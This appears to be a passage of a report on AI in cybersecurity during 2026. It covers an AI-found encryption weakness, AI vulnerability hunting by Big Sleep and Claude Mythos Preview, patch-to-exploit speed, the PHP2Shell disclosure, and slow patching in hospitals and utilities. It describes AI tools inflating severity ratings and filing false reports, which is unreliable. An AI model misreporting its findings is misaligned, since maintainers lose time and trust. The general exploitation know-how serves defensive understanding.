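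Outsiders can't check the secret findings, but Britain's NCSC has provided some confirmation. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation is less independent than it might seem, although it has mathematicians who can judge a proof. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

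The secrecy led to a lot of guessing, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the main theories. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the weakness might affect 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken". Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. However, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that RSA-2048 was not broken. These accounts don't establish which algorithm is affected.

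Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may call a 128-bit system broken if somebody finds an attack that takes 2^100 steps, even though a machine doing a trillion steps a second would need 40 billion years to carry it out. This could explain how officials can call a discovery valid and urgent while seeing no immediate threat. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Nobody has published how much computing power that would take, which is the most important number in this case.

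### The dispute over pausing research

Faisal summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request from the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. But on 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA was disputing accounts of such a request. The companies' joint statement had not announced a pause.

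Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that slowing the research would be a mistake. People trust a cipher because many experts have openly tried to break it and failed. If researchers stop trying, the flaws remain but users no longer hear about them. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep a mathematical discovery to themselves, so a pause would not stop an adversary from finding the same thing. But she wants careful disclosure, with time to assess a discovery and protect the systems it affects. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers already held this view of open testing long before AI could do any of the testing.

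Her argument is very strong for schemes like HAWK, which nobody has deployed yet, but weaker for research that turns a known weakness in a deployed system into a practical attack. Once researchers know that an algorithm is weak, its users already have enough reason to start replacing it. Developing a faster attack shows how urgently they need to do so, but it also makes the attack worth stealing. Pausing this work could help if rivals are some years behind and users spend those years replacing the algorithm. If rivals are only months behind, a pause would mostly leave defenders knowing less about the danger.

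### Moving to post-quantum standards

Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers. Governments chose them to resist attacks by quantum computers, but they now also offer a way to avoid the weaknesses that AI has found, since they rest on different mathematics. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the American transition. After the December disclosure, NIST promised an earlier schedule for retiring the old algorithms, according to Soghoian. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse warned that it was not optional. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

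Waiting is risky even before anyone has a working attack. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, according to the NSA release that Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. An organisation is in trouble if

x + y > z

where x is how long its data must stay secret, y is how long migration takes, and z is how long it will be until somebody can break the old algorithm. If a company's data must stay secret for ten years and its migration takes five, it needs the old algorithm to survive for another fifteen. AI could make z much shorter, and nobody outside a few companies and agencies can now estimate it well.

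Websites and phones are adopting post-quantum encryption quickly. About 70% of British internet traffic already has it, Whitehouse said, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

Industrial equipment will take much longer. Pumps and breakers mostly don't hold long-lived secrets, so x may be close to zero, but y can be very large. A controller installed in 2026 with a 15-year working life will run until 2041, six years after the NCSC's 2035 deadline. Upgrades usually have to wait for testing and a planned shutdown, and some controllers may lack the memory for the new algorithms. The smallest signature in NIST's main new signature standard is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature.

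A device that supports only the old signature algorithm will use it to check the update that introduces the new one, so the manufacturer has to deliver that update before anyone can forge the old kind of signature. Some devices store the code that checks signatures in read-only memory, and these have to be replaced.

The oldest equipment has no encryption or signatures, so breaking a cryptographic algorithm would not directly make it less secure. But the break could expose the encrypted connections that engineers use to reach that equipment from outside.

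A hasty migration could itself cause failures. Soghoian compares the likely rush to the effort to fix the Year 2000 bug, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that it could take down important systems. A power company might reasonably fear a botched update next month more than a secret attack that only a few states could carry out.

Owners also can't assume that the next algorithm will last as long as the device. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the real measure of readiness is now agility rather than faith in any one algorithm. Agility means being able to swap one algorithm for another without replacing the equipment. Buyers can demand it in new controllers. For old ones, they can install a newer gateway that encrypts the controller's traffic. A gateway doesn't help the controller check its own updates, so staff would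 have to verify those on another machine before installing them.

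## How AI finds unknown flaws in software

Mistakes in ordinary code are far more common than flaws in the mathematics of cryptography, and programmers have searched for them with automatic tools for decades. AI models have improved the search because they can read the code and work out what it does.

### Guessing, testing and revising

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic runs a typical search. Researchers put a program and its source code (the text programmers write) on a system with no internet connection, then ask an AI agent to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where it might go wrong and runs the program to test the guess. Depending on the result, it confirms the guess, revises it or tries another. It finishes with either a report explaining how to reproduce the problem or a statement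 that it found nothing.

A big program can have thousands of files, so the model first rates each one from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies of the agent then work at once, each on a different file, so they don't all find the same flaw. Another agent reads the finished reports and filters out problems that are real but trivial.

The main older method is fuzzing, which runs a program on many random inputs and checks whether it crashes. Fuzzing takes little effort, but it is poor at finding failures that need a rare combination of values. Suppose a program fails only when two 32-bit numbers in a file each have one particular value. A random file has one chance in 2^64 of containing both, so a fuzzer that tries a million files a second would need almost 600,000 years on average. Someone who reads the code can see both conditions and write a suitable file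 immediately.

Modern fuzzers do better than chance because they keep and vary the inputs that reach new parts of the program. But a fuzzer can run a faulty line many times without the values that make it fail. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one such flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw.

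Reading code has other advantages, which Daniel Stenberg lists in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and servers. AI tools can notice when code does not do what the comment beside it describes. They can also check versions of curl for computers on which the project can't run its other tools.

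Source code makes it much easier for a model to find flaws, but a model can also examine a finished program without it, and Carlini and colleagues did some of their work this way. Manufacturers of industrial controllers usually keep their source code secret, so results from open-source software may overstate how easily AI would find flaws in those devices.

### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

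Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In October 2024 it found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. Google's researchers could not find the flaw by fuzzing, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

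In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, which only attackers had known about, according to Google's *A summer of security*. Google Cloud believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a vulnerability, though Google's threat analysts had supplied intelligence that helped identify the flaw.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated systems in its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37%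 of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

The organisers had planted the flaws, so they knew how many the systems missed. Nobody can know that for ordinary software, so the results of later searches can include the number of flaws found but not the share of the total. Planted flaws may, however, be easier to find than natural ones.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java and six in C. They produced patches for 11, all in Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Most of the rest went on ordinary computing, since the systems combined AI with older techniques. DARPA then offered bonus prizes for work on important open-source packages, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

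### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK, had discovered thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. At first, the company gave access only to selected organisations.

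The oldest flaw Anthropic described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and could let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The FFmpeg flaw was 16 years old, though Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. Developers have patched both. More than 99% of the findings were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic kept their details secret. For some, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the report so that outsiders can later check that the company had the report at the time.

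About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If the search produced about 40 findings, each cost roughly $500 before anyone paid experts to check it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

The gap between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was largest in writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave both models the same set of flaws that Mozilla had already patched in Firefox's JavaScript engine. They also ran both on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and used a five-level scale to grade the worst failure each model caused.

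| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source projects: failures at the two mildest levels | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source projects: complete control of the program | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview also solved every challenge in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real programming problems. Rathod (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* that existing tests can no longer measure how capable the model is. Carlini and colleagues preferred zero-days as a test partly because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported.

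Anthropic says the model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human steering. People still chose the software, designed the search and checked the results. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine and had a working exploit by morning. That would be a very large uplift for a novice, but we can't tell from such anecdotes how often a request like this succeeds.

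By late May the model had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202, according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Six outside security firms did most of the checking. The reviewers judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical. The sample included only findings that the model had rated high or critical, so it is a poor guide to the other 16,800.

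One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. It was in the code, not the underlying mathematics, and a patch has fixed it.

Companies that searched their own software also found many flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Some of that increase may have come from searching harder, but the flaws were almost certainly real, since Mozilla's developers fixed them.

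### Later models and the curl project

Curl's maintainers have published unusually full accounts of what AI tools have found in their code. In May they received a report from Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, they accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing", although he thought AI tools in general were much better than anything before them.

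Curl was a hard target. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were already gone. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a writer with experience in penetration testing, adds that curl offers attackers far fewer ways in than a browser or an operating system.

A scan that finds few flaws doesn't prove that the software has few left. In October curl's developers brought forward a release to fix a flaw they rated high severity, a rating they had given only twice since 2021. The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). In his weekly email of 14 November, Stenberg credited Anthropic with finding the serious flaw. By then AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, had found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or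 person, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026).

curl joined Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects because of the serious flaw. The service's first report, in November, listed 45 vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg says the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining finding was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Anthropic doesn't officially say which model the service uses, so these results can't be attributed to a particular model.

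Models that Anthropic sells openly also find many flaws. In the three weeks after the company released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code.

### False reports and inflated severity

A few years ago, AI tools mostly annoyed maintainers. People used them to send curl so many reports of invented vulnerabilities that the project stopped paying rewards for reports. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that such reports had practically disappeared since spring. Curl had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months, all made with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate. Most also included a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability.

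AI tools still overstate the seriousness of the faults they find. In the November scan, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, almost exactly the same share that the security firms had judged real in May. But only 11% met curl's recently tightened standards for a vulnerability. Many of the others described faults that no user had ever run into. However, the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low in severity.

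Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed, but the people who maintain the software have tended to give lower ratings. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may know better how people use their software, and some may be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

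Both the May checks and Garrity's comparison suggest cutting Anthropic's counts of serious flaws by about 40%. That would still leave well over 3,000 serious flaws in open-source software alone.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that about nine in ten findings are real, because by September the ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). But the withdrawn findings made up 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, which is about the error rate that Anthropic's claim implies. Withdrawing a mistaken report can take minutes and fixing a real flaw can take weeks, so comparing the two counts overstates the error rate while most findings still await a fix. More of the waiting reports could still turn out to be wrong.

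Garrity's complaint about the record-keeping is harder to answer, because Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings while its ledger listed 202. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier also objected that the company was asking people to trust numbers they couldn't check. Some details have to stay secret until flaws are patched, but that doesn't explain why two public totals disagree.

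Even accurate reports take time to deal with. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. Some maintainers of other projects asked Anthropic to slow down.

### What smaller models can find

Mythos Preview may also be less special than Anthropic suggested. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, tested eight small or cheap models on two of Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries. He gave each model only the relevant piece of code, with some explanation. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

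Fort had already done much of the searching by choosing the code. For the OpenBSD flaw, his question also hinted at what to look for. In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep made the task harder by giving five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file and asking each model eight times to find the vulnerability. According to the essay on Mythos Preview's capabilities, no model correctly identified either flaw, and most attempts failed even when Semgrep named the right part of the file.

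AISLE then built a simple scanner that searches a whole program without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using very small models, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Semgrep's stronger models had missed the same flaw, so Fort seems right that a well-designed search matters a great deal. But AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way, so subtle flaws may still require a stronger model.

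Small models also raise many false alarms. A reader pointed out that one of Fort's models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after the developers had fixed it. Fort therefore ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the fixed code in 12 of 18. A model that called everything flawed would have done just as well on the original test.

False alarms matter so much because most code is sound. If a fraction r of the pieces of code in a program are flawed, and a model flags a fraction s of the flawed pieces and f of the sound ones, the share of its reports that are real is

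r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose that one piece of code in a thousand is flawed and the model flags every flawed piece. If it also flags 1% of the sound pieces, about 9% of its reports are real, or one for every ten false ones. If it flags two-thirds of the sound pieces, as in Fort's test, only 0.15% of its reports are real. That last figure is too pessimistic for ordinary code, because the fixed code in Fort's test closely resembled the flawed version.

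A system can remove most of these false alarms if it can run the program and reproduce the failure. Automatic checkers can recognise errors in how a program handles memory. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs of this kind that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. A cheap model with a good automatic checker could therefore find many such flaws, but it would have more trouble with flaws that break a security rule without causing a crash.

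Other attempts to reproduce the discoveries have also given mixed results. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 and concluded that defenders should assume attackers already have these capabilities. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how the engineer who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998 tried openly available tools. A model small enough for an ordinary workstation could not carry out the search procedure, so the engineer used a larger open-weight model on a company's servers.

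Direct comparisons suggest that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on some tasks and ordinary on others. The essay on its capabilities cites ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview took full control with 16 to 18 of 41 known flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so with one or two. In tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos Preview was also well ahead of GPT-5.5 at finding website flaws from the code alone, but XBOW thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most work. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models* ranked Mythos Preview 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found of one common website type. It may deserve a higher rank, because Semgrep graded it differently from the other models and had it look for many types of flaw at once.

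Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sells access to its models, while AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell security products or services. Schneier, who cited AISLE's test as evidence that the claims about Mythos Preview were hype, advises AISLE, according to the essay. The maintainers' verdicts are therefore especially useful. Even Stenberg, one of the most sceptical about Mythos Preview, thinks that any project scanning its code with AI for the first time will probably find a huge number of flaws.

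## How quickly known flaws are attacked and fixed

Finding a flaw protects people only once developers have written a patch and owners have installed it. Until then, attackers can exploit the flaw, and the patch itself helps them do so.

### What attackers learn from a patch

Anyone who compares a program before and after a patch can see where the flaw was and often what kind of mistake caused it. Open-source projects publish the changes line by line. For other software, specialists can compare the compiled programs, which takes more skill. An attacker can then write an exploit for the old version, which still runs on every machine whose owner hasn't updated it.

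An AI model can read hundreds of software changes, pick out one that probably fixes a security flaw, and test for the flaw on a private copy of the old version. This is easier than finding a zero-day because the developers' fix shows where to look. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, thinks people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster, even without the source code (interview in Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

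On 17 July 2026 the developers of WordPress, which many websites use to manage their pages, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site without a password. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). In 2025 the NCSC was still measuring the gap between disclosure and exploitation in days. The speed of the WordPress attacks doesn't prove that the attackers used AI.

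Faster exploits do the most harm to owners who used to patch in time. If attackers once needed five days to write an exploit and now need 90 minutes, an owner who patches after six days goes from one day of exposure to almost six. An owner who patches after six weeks goes from 37 days to almost 42, a much smaller proportional increase, because that owner was already exposed for most of the six weeks.

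Quick patching still helps. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a program for managing web servers, released a fix about 28 hours after they confirmed a serious flaw. More than 98% of servers now run an updated version, according to cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026). Webhosting.today (2026) reported that the number of probably compromised internet addresses fell from 44,000 on 30 April to about 2,000 on 4 May. But attackers had already had 64 days to use the flaw, and a patch alone doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier.

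### How often attackers strike first

The security company VulnCheck compares the date it first sees evidence that attackers have used a flaw with the date the flaw was published. The percentages below come from the counts in its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| First known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 29.0% | 23.4% |
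| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 days to a year after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

In 2024, attackers struck on or before publication day in 23.6% of cases (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026*). The share rose in 2025 and then fell back in 2026, which would be surprising if AI were giving attackers large numbers of zero-days. Investigators sometimes discover early attacks long afterwards, so the 2026 figure may rise.

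The increase was in flaws attacked in the month after publication. VulnCheck counted 75 of these in six months, compared with 80 in all of 2025. One would expect this if AI helped attackers more with published flaws than with unknown ones, but the figures can't show that AI was the cause. They also stop in June, before most of the year's flaws were published.

Google's counts of zero-days don't show a surge either. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 that attackers used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. In May 2026 Google reported the first attacker it had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

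Rapid7 (2026), which sells security services, found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. This count leaves out older and milder flaws, so it can double even when the total number of exploited flaws grows slowly. Counts of published exploit code rose by 16.5% in 2025, but they are less useful. VulnCheck (2026) attributes much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work.

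### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use PHP. In 2024 an outside audit drew attention to one of two flaws later known together as PHP2Shell. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the possible fixes risked breaking other software or making servers easier to crash. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so work on a fix stopped and restarted for months, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

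In 2026 PHP joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. The security company Calif audited PHP under the programme and, on 11 August, reported flaws that together could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Its report included a working exploit. OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits. How much AI contributed to the discovery is unclear, since PHP's developers had known about one flaw for two years and Calif credited another researcher with the first exploit.

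The developers then kept the flaws secret for almost ten weeks. The PHP project publishes only source code, and most servers run versions packaged by other organisations, each of which needed time to prepare the fix. The developers also helped to arrange fixes for some versions that PHP no longer supports, and gave companies such as Cloudflare time to prepare filters to protect unpatched sites.

The secrecy broke down in the last few days. According to an Amazon statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), somebody tried the exploit on one of the company's decoy servers on 17 October, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker had learned of it. Rumours appeared on social media on 19 October. Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit, and copies kept circulating after the company deleted it. The PHP Foundation brought its announcement forward by a day but couldn't release the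 patch immediately, because distributors were still packaging it.

Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a company that distributes software packages, released the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the early release. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) argues that the reports don't withstand scrutiny and that the decision was wrong. Amazon's decoy servers did record several attempted attacks that morning, but Amazon couldn't tell whether any would have worked on a real server. The early release protected Chainguard's customers, but it also let anyone study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

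The official patches came out at 14:00 UTC. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, as did Japanese banks. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that by 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. On 24 October a researcher's decoy server recorded a successful attack.

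By 29 October the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Another company, Dream, found records of an attacker who had targeted 240 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in four countries and broken into 24, including two that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated network. On the other 22, the attacker only left a way to return later. Dream also found AI coding tools on the attacker's system, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese group partly because of the language and tools used. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a break-in at a European government body that also showed signs of AI agents.

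Nobody reported the mass exploitation that many had feared. The exploit was difficult to use because it depended on conditions that hold on a quiet test machine but change constantly on a busy server, so attackers had to adapt it to each kind of target. Several demonstrations on social media worked only on specially modified software. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) attributes the outcome partly to this luck and partly to the weeks of secrecy, which let the largest hosting companies prepare.

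In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle the question, because the precautions may have kept it small. The WordPress flaw could be exploited with a single request, and a PHP flaw as easy to exploit could have done far more damage.

Many servers will stay vulnerable. A scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them (15%) openly reported a version that no longer gets updates. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. In November, researchers found a related flaw that reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

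### Counting flaws and attacks

PHP's two flaws were a tiny part of the year's total. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than it had fixed in any previous full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* by Krebs on Security.

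VulnCheck reports that attackers started using 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those months, down from 1.9% a year earlier. That implies about 35,000 flaws were published by the end of June and some 65,000 in the next four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate.

If 1.4% of published flaws are exploited, 50,000 published flaws would mean 700 exploited ones and 100,000 would mean 1,400. The number exploited can rise even while the percentage falls, since 1.9% of 50,000 is 950 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. But if attackers had only enough time and interest to use 700 flaws, doubling the number published from 50,000 would halve the share to 0.7%. Clubic reported in November that the share was still near 1.4%. If that holds for the whole year, attackers are starting to use many more flaws than the 884 of 2025.

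The 495 flaws include many older ones, so the 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw. Attackers used barely 1% of the flaws published in 2025 during that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). These figures also don't measure damage, and one flaw in widely used software can cause more damage than hundreds of others, as NotPetya showed.

Flaws found with AI are about as likely to be exploited as other flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%.

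### A shrinking stock or a growing backlog

Any version of a program contains a finite number of flaws. If AI helps developers find and fix flaws faster than new code adds them, attackers will eventually have fewer to exploit. Microsoft's October total and the 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox are consistent with this hopeful view.

How many flaws remain can be estimated from how often separate searches find the same ones. If one team finds a flaws, another finds b, and m of them are the same, the total is roughly

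N = a × b ÷ m

If two teams each find 20 flaws and have ten in common, they should expect about 40 in all, but if they have only one in common, they should expect about 400. It is therefore mildly encouraging that several teams found the same PHP flaws. But this estimate assumes that the searches are independent, and teams with similar AI models probably look in similar places, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

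Better models also find flaws that earlier ones missed. Curl's maintainers were still confirming new vulnerabilities in October and November, after AI tools had led to hundreds of fixes. Defenders are exposed to the flaws that attackers' best tools can find, and the number of those flaws can grow even if nobody changes the code.

The less hopeful reading is that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. A project that receives 30 valid reports a month but can fix only 20 adds ten to its backlog each month. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported VulnCheck's latest count of Anthropic's public ledger in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. The number of fixes had risen by 15 since September. Anthropic's records have been incomplete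 before, but even twice as many fixes would leave more than 90% of the flaws unfixed.

Most of these flaws are still secret, which limits the immediate danger. VulnCheck (2026) knew of only one flaw found by Anthropic's project that attackers had used. But secrecy protects less when several teams can find the same flaw within months, as they did with PHP.

Funding would help with repairs by paying the few people who understand the code. The PHP Foundation (2026) won a grant for a security team in May. Even so, Whittaker reports that bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors has stayed about the same. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the foundation now wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security.

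Francis deSouza of Google Cloud thinks that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition creates a "critical window of risk" (*Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, 2026). This window will probably last much longer for some kinds of software than for others. A company like Microsoft can hire people to write patches, and its customers can install hundreds of fixes in a single update. Volunteer projects have far fewer people to write them. When a manufacturer no longer supports a device, finding another flaw in it mainly helps attackers, unless the owner can replace or isolate the device.

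### Why hospitals and utilities patch slowly

A hospital often can't update a scanner or an infusion pump itself, because the manufacturer controls the software and has to check that a change doesn't affect a measurement or a dose. The hospital then has to take the machine out of use, which may mean postponing patients' appointments. Expensive machines can also outlast the manufacturer's support for their software. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England about two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used.

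Utilities face similar delays. If a plant can install patches only during a yearly maintenance stop, a patch released on a random day waits six months on average. A small water company may have no full-time security staff. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, notes that an organisation's size may greatly affect how quickly it can respond.

Waiting can also be reasonable. Attackers never use most published flaws, while any patch might stop a pump or corrupt a reading. For example, if an untested patch has a 1% chance of halting a plant, and waiting a month carries a 0.2% chance of an equally harmful attack, the operator should spend the month testing. If AI raises the chance of an attack to 2%, the operator should install the patch immediately. Operators rarely know these probabilities, and a policy that was sensible when exploits took weeks to develop may now be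 dangerous.

Owners may not know they have the vulnerable software. PHP can run inside a firewall or on a device's management page, and the owner then has to wait for the manufacturer to supply the fix. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo warned that attackers could search for exposed industrial equipment the same way Dream's attacker searched for firewalls.

Owners who can't patch equipment quickly can disconnect it from the internet or put a traffic filter in front of it. The filter needs patches too, but staff can usually install them without stopping the equipment.

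## How AI agents carry out intrusions

An attacker who gets into one machine still has to explore the network and spread through it, which has often taken skilled people weeks or months. AI agents can now do much of this work, while people choose the targets and make a few important decisions.
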